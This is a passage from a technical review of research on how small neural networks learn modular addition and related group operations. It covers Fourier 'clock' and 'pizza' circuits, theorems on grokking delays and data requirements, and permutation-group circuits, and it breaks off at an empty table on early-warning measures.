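Modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all sum to 1. The clock algorithm gives that answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, while the pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. When a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and the pizza algorithm gives all answers nearly equal scores, so the network needs other frequencies to distinguish them. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network's embeddings, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, and the standard transformer's was 100%.

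The pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. When the researchers varied the strength of attention between the two designs, networks with weak attention mostly resembled the pizza, and those with strong attention mostly resembled the clock. The switch came at a higher attention strength in wider networks.

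Both descriptions apply to a minority of the trained networks. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect held-out accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Among the rest, Zhong and colleagues found embeddings arranged along lines and three-dimensional curves, which they left for future study. Their strict test for a circle required each of the first four principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, to be almost a pure wave. A network that mixed two frequencies in one component could fail the test even if it used rotation.

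Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged this distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped the feed-forward neurons by frequency and analysed the inputs to each group as a whole, before the layer sets negative values to zero. In the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of a clock and a pizza, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group, and the points formed the same kind of disc. The neurons in both networks were most active when a and b were close together, which was thought to distinguish the pizza from the clock. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

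Their measurements are good evidence against attention as the main multiplier in these networks. A layer can multiply without attention by squaring a sum, since (u + v)² contains the term 2uv. Pearce and colleagues used this to build a network from one circular embedding and five neurons. If each neuron squares its input, the network gives exactly the right answers, and its scores have the same form as the pizza's except that the factor in a − b is squared. Setting negative inputs to zero instead of squaring works approximately the same way. A neuron that receives a sum of waves in a and b can therefore output something close to a product. This may be why Nanda and colleagues, who fitted the neurons' outputs, found products of waves, while later researchers who fitted the inputs found sums.

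The scores still differ between the two designs. The standard transformer's scores depended much less on the distance between a and b, so something after the neurons' inputs must compensate for that distance. The evidence that residues lie on circles and that the scores are sums of cosines does not depend on how the multiplication happens. The original account of the multiplication is now doubtful, as is the idea that small changes in design produce two unrelated algorithms.

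### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a single description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, that is meant to cover the clock, the pizza and perceptrons. At modulus 66, for example, the answer's remainder modulo 6 narrows it down to one coset (here, a set of residues with the same remainder), its remainder modulo 11 narrows it down to another, and only one residue belongs to both.

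At modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value for all residues with the same remainder modulo 6. These residues form a coset, and a neuron tuned to the wave responds equally to all of them. The modulus 67 is prime, so its residues can't be divided into cosets this way. But residues that differ by six are still neighbours on a circle of frequency 11, so the neuron responds most strongly to a run such as 0, 6, 12 and 18, and more weakly to residues further along. McCracken and colleagues call this run an approximate coset. Each frequency marks a different approximate coset containing the right answer, which is the only residue they all share.

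The account also explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound for networks that choose m frequencies at random and give them equal weight. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δ × m points, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For modulus 113, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus ten times as large requires only about two more. In their experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. At modulus 66 the networks also preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets, which is the most direct support for the comparison with the theorem.

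The researchers tested the underlying description on transformers and perceptrons with one to four layers. In perceptrons, they could replace the neurons with simple waves in a and b without losing perfect accuracy. In transformers, this worked for the first layer, but the later layers also needed waves in a + b.

The approximate-coset account describes the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out the same plan. Both fit the plan, but it is so loose that almost any neuron tuned to one wave qualifies, because a cosine is positive over an unbroken half of its circle and the definition allows an approximate coset to be a run of any length. The stronger claims are that most neurons are tuned to one wave and that a few frequencies suffice, and these agree with what Nanda and colleagues had found. The earlier, more detailed descriptions are still needed to explain how a particular network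 multiplies.

McCracken and colleagues list two open problems. Nobody knows why perceptrons with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings use nearly every possible frequency, or why adding embeddings or another layer reduces this to a few. There is also no useful bound on how many neurons each frequency requires. They conjecture that their account extends to other groups, partly because other researchers found coset-based circuits in networks trained on permutations.

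### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

The first Fourier analyses seemed to show that networks use a different method for multiplication than for addition. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The embeddings for addition and subtraction had a few strong frequencies, while those for multiplication used all frequencies about equally, with stronger cosines than sines.

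Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that this result comes from listing the residues in the wrong order. Multiplication of nonzero residues is addition of exponents, so a network that has learned the rule should have embeddings that form waves in the exponents. The exponent of a residue is its discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, with powers of 3, a wave that is smooth in the exponents looks like this:

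| Residues in order of exponent | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

| Residues in numerical order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wave | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Nguyen trained a transformer on 30% of the table for multiplication modulo 113, excluding zero, with the settings of Nanda and colleagues. With the residues in numerical order, the embeddings had no key frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its strength at a single frequency. With the residues sorted by discrete logarithm, the embeddings had four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 neurons exceeded the 85% threshold.

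The two findings are compatible. By a classical result in number theory, a wave in the exponents, taken together with its matching sine, has exactly the same strength at every nonzero ordinary frequency. A few such waves would therefore produce the flat spectrum that Furuta and colleagues saw. The excess of cosines also fits if most of those waves had even frequencies, because a wave with an even frequency takes the same value at a and −a.

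Another experiment by Furuta and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took a transformer trained on addition, froze everything except the embeddings and the output matrix, and retrained it on multiplication. It learned faster than an untrained network, and so did a multiplication network retrained on addition. Freezing the embeddings instead hurt learning in both directions. These results would be expected if the two tasks share the same machinery and differ only in how the residues are labelled. However, the method is not fully reliable, because a frozen subtraction network could not even relearn subtraction.

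All of Nguyen's four frequencies except 47 give several residues the same position, which could not happen in the addition network. It happens here because the exponents run from 0 to 111, and 112 has many factors. Frequency 56 has only two positions, one for even exponents and one for odd, and frequency 8 has fourteen. The network therefore seems to rely heavily on exact cosets, as McCracken and colleagues would predict.

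In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found the same pattern at ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. At modulus 113, it appeared with about 80% of the seeds. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal but does not report the number of seeds or what the remaining networks learned. The evidence, which consists of spectra and activation patterns, is also less complete than for addition. Nguyen did not remove the key frequencies to see whether the network failed, and the results do not show whether it multiplies the waves as the clock algorithm does or as the pizza algorithm does.

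### Fourier structure and generalisation

Many networks get held-out pairs right by using the rotation algorithm, but this does not explain why some generalise only after a delay, because networks that generalise without a delay learn the same algorithm. Manning-Coe and colleagues produced both kinds of run by changing only the scale of the initial weights. They measured how far each neuron's weights concentrate on single waves, scoring 1 for a single sine or cosine and 0.5 for an even split between the sine and cosine of one frequency. The average score was 0.43 for networks that grokked and 0.53 for those that learned steadily.

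The two groups stored the algorithm differently. Some of the steadily trained networks stayed accurate with far more of their weights set to zero than the other group. In one setting with stronger weight decay, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by five percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers raised the batch size from 64 to 200, so it depends on particular settings and is not a general result of steady learning.

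Periodic weights can also appear in networks that do not generalise. One small network that Pearce and colleagues trained without weight decay began to generalise and then went back to memorising, but its embeddings were still periodic. Some frequencies stood out weakly in the runs that failed because (a, b) and (b, a) were always on the same side of the training/test split.

Swaroop (2026) gives the most detailed case in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, training perceptrons without embeddings on addition modulo 97 with some of the labels wrong. With 30% wrong labels, held-out accuracy was 0.40%, below chance. Swaroop then built a new network from ideal waves, using each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases (where its waves begin). The new network averaged 95.8% accuracy over 15 seeds. Rebuilding networks that had only just fitted their training sets in the same way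 also gave substantial accuracy.

Swaroop concludes that the networks had already encoded the algorithm while memorising, and that grokking sharpens it. The experiment shows that the frequencies and phases contained nearly all the information needed. But the rebuilding procedure gave every neuron equal strength and discarded whatever else its weights contained, including the memorised answers. Swaroop in effect did by hand a cleanup that never happened in the original networks, even with up to 500,000 training steps.

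The input weights of these perceptrons formed a wave that jumped between two levels, rather than the smooth cosine seen in earlier ones. When Swaroop built networks from scratch, the two-level wave was slightly more accurate than the cosine for ReLU neurons, but less accurate for neurons that square their input. The sines and cosines in the standard account may therefore depend partly on the activation function.

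A network can also generalise on a small addition table without arranging its embeddings in the expected circle. Ootani trained 42 copies of the transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 7 and another 42 on addition modulo 10. Held-out accuracy had almost no relation to how strongly the embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies. This may not apply to larger networks, because embeddings of only 16 numbers and at most ten residues leave little room for several circles.

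Ootani's successful networks produced more periodic scores than the unsuccessful ones, but Ootani points out that this is partly true by definition. Addition modulo 10 is periodic, so any network that follows the rule will produce periodic scores, whatever method it uses. For the same reason, periodic scores alone would not have established the rotation algorithm at modulus 113. The case for that algorithm depends on the weights using only a few frequencies and on performance getting worse when those frequencies are removed.

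A complete description of the finished algorithm does not explain how training arrives at it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this objection to much of the earlier work. Fourier features can represent modular addition, but this does not mean that gradient descent has to find them, and a theory that describes the weights in terms of waves from the start assumes part of the answer.

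## What has been proved about learning modular addition

Theorems now cover several parts of this process: why networks fail on held-out pairs early in training, how many pairs are enough later, which weights the network should end up with, and how long the delay lasts. None of them follows a transformer trained with AdamW from start to finish. Most describe the much simpler network that Gromov used. It has no attention and no embeddings, and its single hidden layer squares its inputs:

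score for c = sum over hidden units of w(c) × (u(a) + v(b))²

Each hidden unit has one weight u for every possible first operand, one weight v for every second operand and one weight w for every answer.

### Why networks fail at first

Early in training, the weights of a wide network barely move, so its scores change almost in proportion to the changes in its weights. In this phase, called the kernel regime, the network behaves like a linear method with fixed features. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and here the initial weights determine the kernel. A kernel method scores a new input by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, and training adjusts only these coefficients.

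Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that no such method can learn modular addition from a small share of the table if it treats all symbols alike. The argument uses symmetry:

1. Rewrite the table as triples (a, b, c), with a target of p if c is the right answer and 0 otherwise. There are p³ triples, and each pair in the table accounts for p of them.
2. The random initial weights favour no symbol. If we shuffle the names of the first operands, the second operands and the answers separately, training gives the same result under the new names. The average error on addition therefore equals the average error over all the shuffled tables.
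3. With n training triples, the kernel method can only produce combinations of n functions, and it fixes these functions before it sees any targets.
4. Apart from a constant, the shuffled tables are spread evenly over (p − 1)³ independent directions. On average, n functions can capture at most n/(p − 1)³ of a table, so n has to be a fixed share of all the triples. That means a fixed share of all the pairs.

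By the theorem, there is a constant C such that, with fewer than C × p² training pairs, the expected square loss is at least half that of a method that scores everything zero. Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that the kernel version of their network can fit its training targets perfectly if it is wide enough. Together, the two results predict a network that memorises without generalising.

The theorem gives no value for C, so we cannot use it to determine whether the usual 30% of the table is too little. It also concerns square loss, not accuracy. If a network gives every right answer a tenth of its target score and every wrong answer zero, its loss is 81% of the loss from scoring everything zero, but all its answers are right. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit holds for accuracy.

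Their experiments fit the theory. The kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training set, then changed greatly. A one-layer transformer showed the same pattern, although they trained it with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. Shrinking the initial weights, which forces a network out of the kernel regime before it can fit the data, closed the gap between training and held-out accuracy but also slowed generalisation.

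### A kernel method that learns its features

The lower bound applies only to kernels chosen before training. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes a kernel machine that updates its kernel during training and groks modular arithmetic without gradient descent on weights.

The machine first fits the training set with an ordinary kernel. It then measures how sensitive its predictions are to each direction in the input space, by taking the outer product of the prediction's gradient with itself and averaging over the training examples. The next kernel uses this matrix, called the average gradient outer product, to give more weight to the directions that affected the predictions most, and the cycle repeats. The machine fits the training set perfectly in every round, but its held-out accuracy starts near zero and rises sharply after several rounds.

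The learned matrix consists of blocks in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place, like the rows of the addition table. Such matrices decompose naturally into sines and cosines, so this machine learns the same Fourier structure as the networks.

This is strong evidence that delayed generalisation comes from learning features. Weight decay cannot be shrinking a memorising circuit, because the machine has no such weights. The result does not show that neural networks learn their features in the same way.

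### How many pairs are enough

Outside the kernel regime, Mohamadi and colleagues proved a much more favourable result for the quadratic network. It uses the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the training pair where that lead is smallest. Larger weights make every margin larger, so the theorem compares the margin with the size of the network's largest weight. If a network with a suitable number of hidden units (at least 8p) has nearly the best possible margin by this measure, its error rate on n random training pairs is at most about

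√(p^(5/3) / n)

ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of pairs needed therefore grows as p^(5/3), and the share of the table falls as p^(−1/3). That is about 21% at modulus 113 and 10% at modulus 1,009. Making the modulus eight times as large halves the share. In the kernel regime, by contrast, the required share does not shrink as the modulus grows.

Training on more than these percentages of the table does not guarantee that a network will generalise. At modulus 113, the formula allows an error rate of 45% even when the training set is as large as the whole table. It guarantees 99% accuracy from less than a full table only when the modulus is more than a trillion. The theorem is useful for showing how the requirement grows, but it provides almost no information about any table that researchers have used.

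The evidence for that growth rate is limited too. In the conference version of the paper, Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks at six moduli from 113 to 613, with training sets of 2p^1.5, 3p^1.5, 4p^1.5 and 2p^(5/3) pairs. They conclude that the results support p^(5/3). But the ratio of p^(5/3) to p^1.5 increases by only about a third over that range of moduli, so it is hard to distinguish the two rates from this experiment.

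The theorem also describes the network at the end of training, and assumes that training reaches a suitable solution. Mohamadi and colleagues chose to limit the largest weight because earlier work had linked this limit to AdamW. According to that work, if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a point that meets the standard conditions for minimising the loss with a cap on every weight. Such a point may not have a large margin. Their own experiments used gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight. The theory requires that this weight not grow with the modulus, and it did not.

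### Gromov's explicit weights

A good solution has to exist before training can find it. Gromov wrote one down for the quadratic network. Hidden unit k has the weights

u(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ)

v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ)

where φ and ψ are random angles, drawn separately for each unit. Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces the product of the two cosines, which contains a wave in a + b shifted by φ + ψ. Multiplying by w(c) cancels that shift and leaves the term

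½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For the right answer, this term is ½ in every hidden unit, so it adds up across units. For a wrong answer, it is positive in some units and negative in others, so the total is close to zero. The other terms from the squaring keep a random angle and mostly cancel too. A short calculation for 500 hidden units gives the right answer a score of about 250, with the leftover terms typically shifting each score by about 22. Wider networks are more accurate because the right answer's total grows in proportion to the width, while the leftovers grow only as the square root of the width.

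The same weights work for any sum of a function of a and a function of b, such as a² + b². Gromov found no formula for multiplication, but replacing a, b and c with their exponents, and p with p − 1, in the addition formula gives one for nonzero residues.

Researchers disagree about whether training finds this solution. Gromov trained networks with gradient descent and with AdamW, and checked whether the angle in w(c) equalled the sum of the other two. The differences clustered around zero, more tightly for AdamW. However, the trained angles cancelled the leftover terms better than independent random angles would. Mohamadi and colleagues write in a footnote that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution. They give no measurements there, so it is unclear whether their networks lacked the matching angles or differed from the formula only in details.

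### Why waves have the largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that the weights with the largest margin for their size are periodic. The proof covers the same quadratic network with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, or 448 at modulus 113. In every largest-margin solution, each hidden unit uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit. Non-periodic weights can also produce correct answers for the whole table, but their margins are smaller for their size.

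The proof measures the network's size by cubing the length of each unit's list of weights, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root. Ordinary weight decay uses squares. Cubes make the proof work because the network's scores are cubic in its weights, so the contributions of separate units add up neatly.

The proof treats the problem as a game. One player chooses the weights, and the other chooses how heavily to count each pair, to minimise the average lead. Morwani and colleagues guess that the second player should count all pairs equally. They find that the individual hidden units with the largest average lead under that choice are single waves, and they combine these units so that every pair has the same lead. Neither player can then do better, so the margin is the largest possible.

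An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the weights with the lowest total of training loss and penalty approach the largest margin. Gradient descent might not find these weights, but in an experiment at modulus 71, a trained quadratic network did reach the predicted margin. A ReLU network with an ordinary penalty also learned periodic weights.

Morwani and colleagues point out that the solution in their proof is a special case of Gromov's scheme. This makes it more plausible that training with a suitable penalty finds weights of Gromov's general form, but it does not establish what happens without a penalty.

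The theorem does not cover grokking, because it assumes that the network trains on the whole table, which leaves no pairs to hold out. It also does not match what transformers learn. At modulus 113 it requires all 56 frequencies, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on five. It better matches perceptrons with one hidden layer and no embeddings, because McCracken and colleagues found that these use nearly every frequency.

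### How the waves emerge during training

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), Yuandong Tian tried to explain how training produces these features. (A different Tian led the mirrored-split experiments.) The theory covers the quadratic network with square loss and divides training into three stages.

1. The output weights learn to fit the training pairs using the random hidden units as they are. The gradient that reaches the hidden layer is at first mostly noise. Weight decay stops the output weights from fitting the data perfectly, and the remaining error gives the hidden layer a weak but useful signal about the answers.
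2. Each hidden unit changes independently, in the direction that increases a quantity Tian calls its energy. To calculate it, subtract the unit's average output, add up its outputs over the training pairs that share an answer, square the total for each answer, and take half the sum of the squares. The energy is high when the unit's output depends strongly on the answer.
3. Once the hidden units have learned some features, they begin to interact. Units with similar outputs push each other apart, and the gradient directs the others towards frequencies that are still missing.

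Tian proved that, for the full table and an odd modulus, every peak of the energy is a wave with a single frequency. The waves follow from the data and the squaring, and are not assumed in advance. Each answer occurs exactly once with every a and once with every b, so a unit without the squaring would have the same total output for all answers, and its energy would be zero.

With only part of the table, the energy has a different shape. Tian proved that a random training set of the order of p log p pairs is enough to preserve the peaks. This is far fewer than p^(5/3), especially at large moduli:

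| Modulus | p^(5/3) pairs | Share of table | p log p pairs | Share of table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 2,640 | 21% | 534 | 4.2% |
| 1,009 | 101,500 | 10% | 6,980 | 0.69% |
| 9,973 | 4,620,000 | 4.6% | 91,800 | 0.09% |

Both columns omit unknown constants, so only the growth rates are meaningful. The two theorems do not conflict, because each gives a sufficient amount under its own assumptions. Tian's result is weaker in one respect, since it guarantees that the right peaks exist but not that a network will reach them and collect as many different frequencies as it needs.

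The results of Tian's experiments, with 20 seeds per setting, follow the p log p curve closely for prime moduli, composite moduli and several other groups. LeDoux's results for transformers at modulus 9,973 also suggest p log p scaling. The transformers trained in a fixed order generalised from 300,000 pairs, which is about three times p log p but only a fifteenth of p^(5/3).

Near the boundary, the learning rate can determine which features a network learns. At modulus 127, with 20% of the table used for training, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned waves, while one with a learning rate of 0.005 learned memorising features with higher energy. The energy can have peaks of both kinds at once, and Tian argues that large steps carry the weights out of the region around the lower peaks.

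### Testing Tian's theory

Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, tested the third stage at modulus 71, using Tian's set-up. The repulsion theorem gives a rule for the sign of the interaction between two units. Among the 200 most similar pairs of units, the rule held for 86.5% at epoch 50 and 98.5% at epoch 300. In a ReLU network, it held for all of them by epoch 500.

Xu regards this as confirming the theorem. But the rule follows from matrix algebra and holds for any set of activations, trained or untrained, so the exceptions must come from numerical error. The rising similarity between units is more informative, because repulsion can matter only if similar units appear. Among those 200 pairs, the typical similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.64, where 1 means identical.

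A better test concerns weight decay. In Tian's theory, the useful signal in the first stage is proportional to the weight decay when the decay is weak, so halving it should roughly double the wait. Xu measured when networks reached 50% held-out accuracy, with five seeds for each value except the smallest:

| Weight decay | Epoch at which the network generalised |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 102 |
| 0.0002 | 101 |
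| 0.0001 | 174 |
| 0.00005 | 312 |
| 0.00001 | 1,527 (one run) |

The prediction works well when weight decay is weak, where a fivefold reduction made the wait 4.9 times as long, but it fails when weight decay is strong, where an increase from 0.0002 to 0.0005 made no difference.

Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay. Tian attributes this to a high learning rate, which lets the hidden layer receive enough of the signal before the output weights have fitted the data. Tian and Xu both trained with Adam, which is close to the usual optimiser. Their networks differ more from the usual setup, since a transformer has to learn its embeddings and attention at the same time as its hidden units. Tian sketches an extension to deeper networks but leaves much of its analysis to future work.

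### The weight-norm delay law

The results so far say little about how many steps the delay lasts. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, from March 2026, Truong and colleagues turned their explanation based on weight norms into a formula:

delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

V_mem is the sum of squared weights when the network has memorised its training set, V_post is the same sum after the network has generalised, and γ is the fraction by which the sum shrinks per step. If γ is constant, these three quantities determine how many steps the sum takes to fall from V_mem to V_post.

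The derivation assumes that the network has fitted its training set so well that the gradient is zero, leaving only weight decay to change the weights. It also assumes that the memorising solution has larger weights than the generalising one, and that the network generalises once its weights have shrunk far enough. Finally, it treats the network as linear with fixed features during the delay. By the paper's estimate, this treatment would require a width well above 2,000, but the transformers in the experiments had a width of 128.

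The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the results on the kernel regime. If the features stayed fixed, the lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues would still apply to the network. They also found that the kernel changes most after the network has fitted the training set. The proof therefore describes how the weights shrink, but assumes that a generalising solution appears along the way.

The proof also has a mistake in its rate, γ, which it sets to the learning rate times the weight decay, or 0.001 in most of the experiments. A weight that shrinks by 0.1% loses 0.2% of its square, so without a gradient V would fall at a rate of 0.002. Truong and colleagues measured about 0.0014 and concluded that AdamW speeds up the decline. But that is slower than the decline from weight decay alone, presumably because the gradient counteracts some of the decay.

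Across 49 runs at seven moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. This shows that the two rise and fall together, but not that the predictions are the right size:

| Modulus | V_mem / V_post | Published prediction | Prediction at the measured rate | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 28.5 | 1,679 | 2,310 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 14.0 | 1,322 | 1,820 | 950 |
| 127 | 7.5 | 1,004 | 1,390 | 585 |

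Truong and colleagues say they used the measured rate, but their published predictions match a rate of 0.002. The formula understates the trend across moduli with either rate. A straight line through the seven averages has a slope of about 2.2, whereas they report 1.08.

The formula fits better when only the weight decay changes. The delay multiplied by the weight decay and divided by the logarithm should be constant, and at the corrected rate it should equal 500. The measured values stayed between 434 and 625 as the weight decay rose from 0.1 to 1. This is the best evidence for the law, since the delay itself changed more than tenfold. At weight decays outside that range, most runs did not generalise.

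Changes in the learning rate fit the prediction less well. If the ratio of the norms stayed the same, a learning rate 20 times smaller should make the delay 20 times longer. Instead, the total time to generalise rose about 120-fold, from 840 to 100,350 steps, and one of the five runs at the lowest rate did not generalise.

Truong and colleagues also used the formula to predict delays shortly after memorisation, by estimating the final norm from the first part of its decline. Over 60 seeds with the same settings, the predictions were off by 34.6% on average, and 57 of them were too long. The delays had a standard deviation of about 19% of their mean, so always guessing the mean would be off by only about 15%. Unlike guessing the mean, however, the formula needs no earlier runs.

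The proof uses ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but networks trained that way never memorised the training set at the settings where networks trained with AdamW grokked in all five runs. Weight decay drove their weights almost to zero first. Generalisation also does not always come with falling weight norms. In Gromov's unregularised networks, the norms began to grow as grokking started, and networks held at a fixed norm can still generalise.

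Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, make a more limited claim about timing in networks whose layers only multiply by matrices, with weight decay on each layer. If the right answers' leads over the wrong ones keep growing at a steady rate, the time needed to reduce the training loss to ε grows as log(1/ε). Under a further assumption about the last part of training, the time needed to simplify the network's internal representation follows a power law, so a network can fit its training data long before it finishes simplifying.

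A purely linear network cannot solve modular addition. Its score for each answer is the sum of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b. Over all pairs (a, b), the right answer and the answer one higher therefore have the same average score, so the network cannot get every pair right. Tan and colleagues extend their argument to ReLU networks only for periods of training when the same hidden units stay active on each training example, and they do not prove that training reaches such a period. They present their experiments on addition modulo 113 as qualitative support.

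## Which findings hold on other algorithmic datasets

Five findings recur in experiments on modular addition: delayed generalisation, the need for enough training data, the benefit of weight decay, the sines and cosines in the trained weights, and internal measures that change before held-out accuracy does. Researchers have checked several of these on other datasets, but rarely all five on the same one.

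### Other operations modulo 97

The datasets most similar to an addition table are tables for other operations on the same residues. Power and colleagues compared how much data each operation needed. Symmetric operations, which give the same answer in either order, tended to need less. For example, x + y needed less than x − y, and x² + xy + y² needed less than x² + xy + y² + x.

One likely reason symmetric operations are easier to learn is that half of the table repeats the other half, so a network can copy the answer for (x, y) to (y, x). A subtraction table is just as redundant in principle, since x − y determines y − x, but a network can use this only after it has learned which residues are each other's negatives.

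Networks did worst on the polynomial x³ + xy² + y. They failed to generalise within the step budget even when trained on 95% of the table, which left only about 470 cells to fill in.

Many of the polynomials that networks do learn reduce to addition or multiplication. Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers for up to 300,000 steps and saw grokking on a² + b², a³ + 2b and ab + a + b, among others. The first two add a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b. The third equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, which is multiplication with every residue renamed.

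Renaming the residues cannot turn the table for x³ + xy² + y (mod 97) into an addition or multiplication table, because renaming doesn't change how many different values each row contains. Every row of an addition table contains all 97 residues, and every row of a multiplication table contains either all 97 or just one. In the table for x³ + xy² + y, the row for x = 0 contains all 97 because the answer is y, but every other row contains only 49 because the answer is a quadratic function of y.

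The polynomial may still be learnable, because networks can also learn rules that are not renamings. For example, Power and colleagues' networks generalised on an operation that divides when the second operand is odd and subtracts when it is even.

Furuta and colleagues' experiments with frozen embeddings show which operations can share an encoding. Embeddings learned on addition helped with subtraction and vice versa, but multiplication was incompatible with both. Some combinations hindered the network even when it trained on 90% of the table.

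The rotation algorithm explains this pattern well, because subtraction uses the same order of residues around the circle as addition, while multiplication orders them by their exponents. Transfer was otherwise limited. Networks trained on elementary arithmetic helped with some linear expressions, but rarely with polynomials of higher degree. When networks were trained on several operations at once, some groups of tasks grokked together and sooner, while other groups interfered with one another.

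The Fourier structure also varied with the operation. Furuta and colleagues tracked two measures during training. The first, the share of frequencies more than half as strong as the strongest, falls when a network learns addition. The second, which compares the strengths of the sines and cosines, falls when it learns multiplication. An experimenter therefore has to know something about the operation before choosing a measure. Listing the residues by exponent, as Nguyen did, would probably make the first measure work for multiplication too.

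### Permutations of five objects

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained perceptrons with 50 seeds on S5, the group of permutations of five objects. The networks consistently fitted the training set early and generalised much later.

The data threshold and the benefit of weight decay also hold on the S5 table, where Power and colleagues measured both in the most detail.

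Operand order usually matters in S5, where only 840 of the 14,400 pairs (about 6%) give the same result when swapped. With a random split, swapping the operands of a training pair therefore almost never gives the answer to a test pair, yet networks still grok.

Rotations round a circle cannot represent S5, the group of permutations of five items, but Chughtai and colleagues argue that networks use a more general version of the rotation algorithm. In their account, the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)).

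Their main S5 network relied on two sets of matrices. The "standard" set consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the "sign" set has a single number for each permutation, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. A candidate answer's standard score is the number of objects it puts in the same place as the right answer, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that differs by one swap scores 2. If the network adds the sign score with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and no other answer gets more than 2.

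These two components explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and keeping only them cut the held-out loss by 70%. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, 16 for the standard matrices and one for the sign. The network learned the sign at about epoch 250 and the standard matrices only at about epoch 50,000, so it could predict whether an answer was even or odd long before it could predict the answer itself. Networks with other seeds learned different sets of matrices, much as addition networks learn different key frequencies.

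### The dispute over how networks combine permutations

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used this set-up for S5 and S6, the permutations of six objects, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the hidden units detect cosets, which here are sets of permutations that send a given object to the same position.

A unit can help determine whether two permutations, applied in turn, move object 1 to place 5. The first moves object 1 to some place, and the second must then move the object in that place to place 5. The unit receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first permutation, depending on where it puts object 1. The second contributes the same values with opposite signs, depending on which place it moves to place 5. The two inputs cancel exactly when the places match.

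The unit also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second unit with all the signs reversed. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of object and place, and together they identify any permutation of five objects. Stander and colleagues found support for this account in that almost every unit received only a few distinct values, which corresponded to the cosets of some subgroup.

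If a network adds up the 25 facts, a candidate's score is the number of objects that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place. This is the standard score plus one, so the scores cannot show which of the two accounts is right. Finding the standard matrices in the hidden layer does not settle the question either, because apart from a constant they contain the same information as the 25 facts.

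The main disagreement is about whether the layer multiplies matrices or adds values that cancel, much like the disagreement over the clock and pizza algorithms. The evidence from individual units favours cancellation in these networks. Stander and colleagues conclude from the dispute that it is very hard to reach confident conclusions even about a small network trained on a well-understood problem.

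### An early-warning test on permutations

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes a measure that should rise before held-out accuracy does. The measure groups the network's internal vectors for the held-out pairs by correct answer, then divides the average squared distance between group centres by the average squared distance of the vectors from their own group's centre. It rises as the vectors for pairs with the same answer cluster together.

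Golwala raised a flag when this ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. For comparison, Golwala also flagged a 25% drop in the weight norm and a 50% drop in a running average of the gradient, measured from the same step. The table gives the step of each event in one run per task, with modulus 97 for the first three:

| Task | Distance ratio | Weight norm | Average gradient | Generalisation |
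|---|---|---|---|---|
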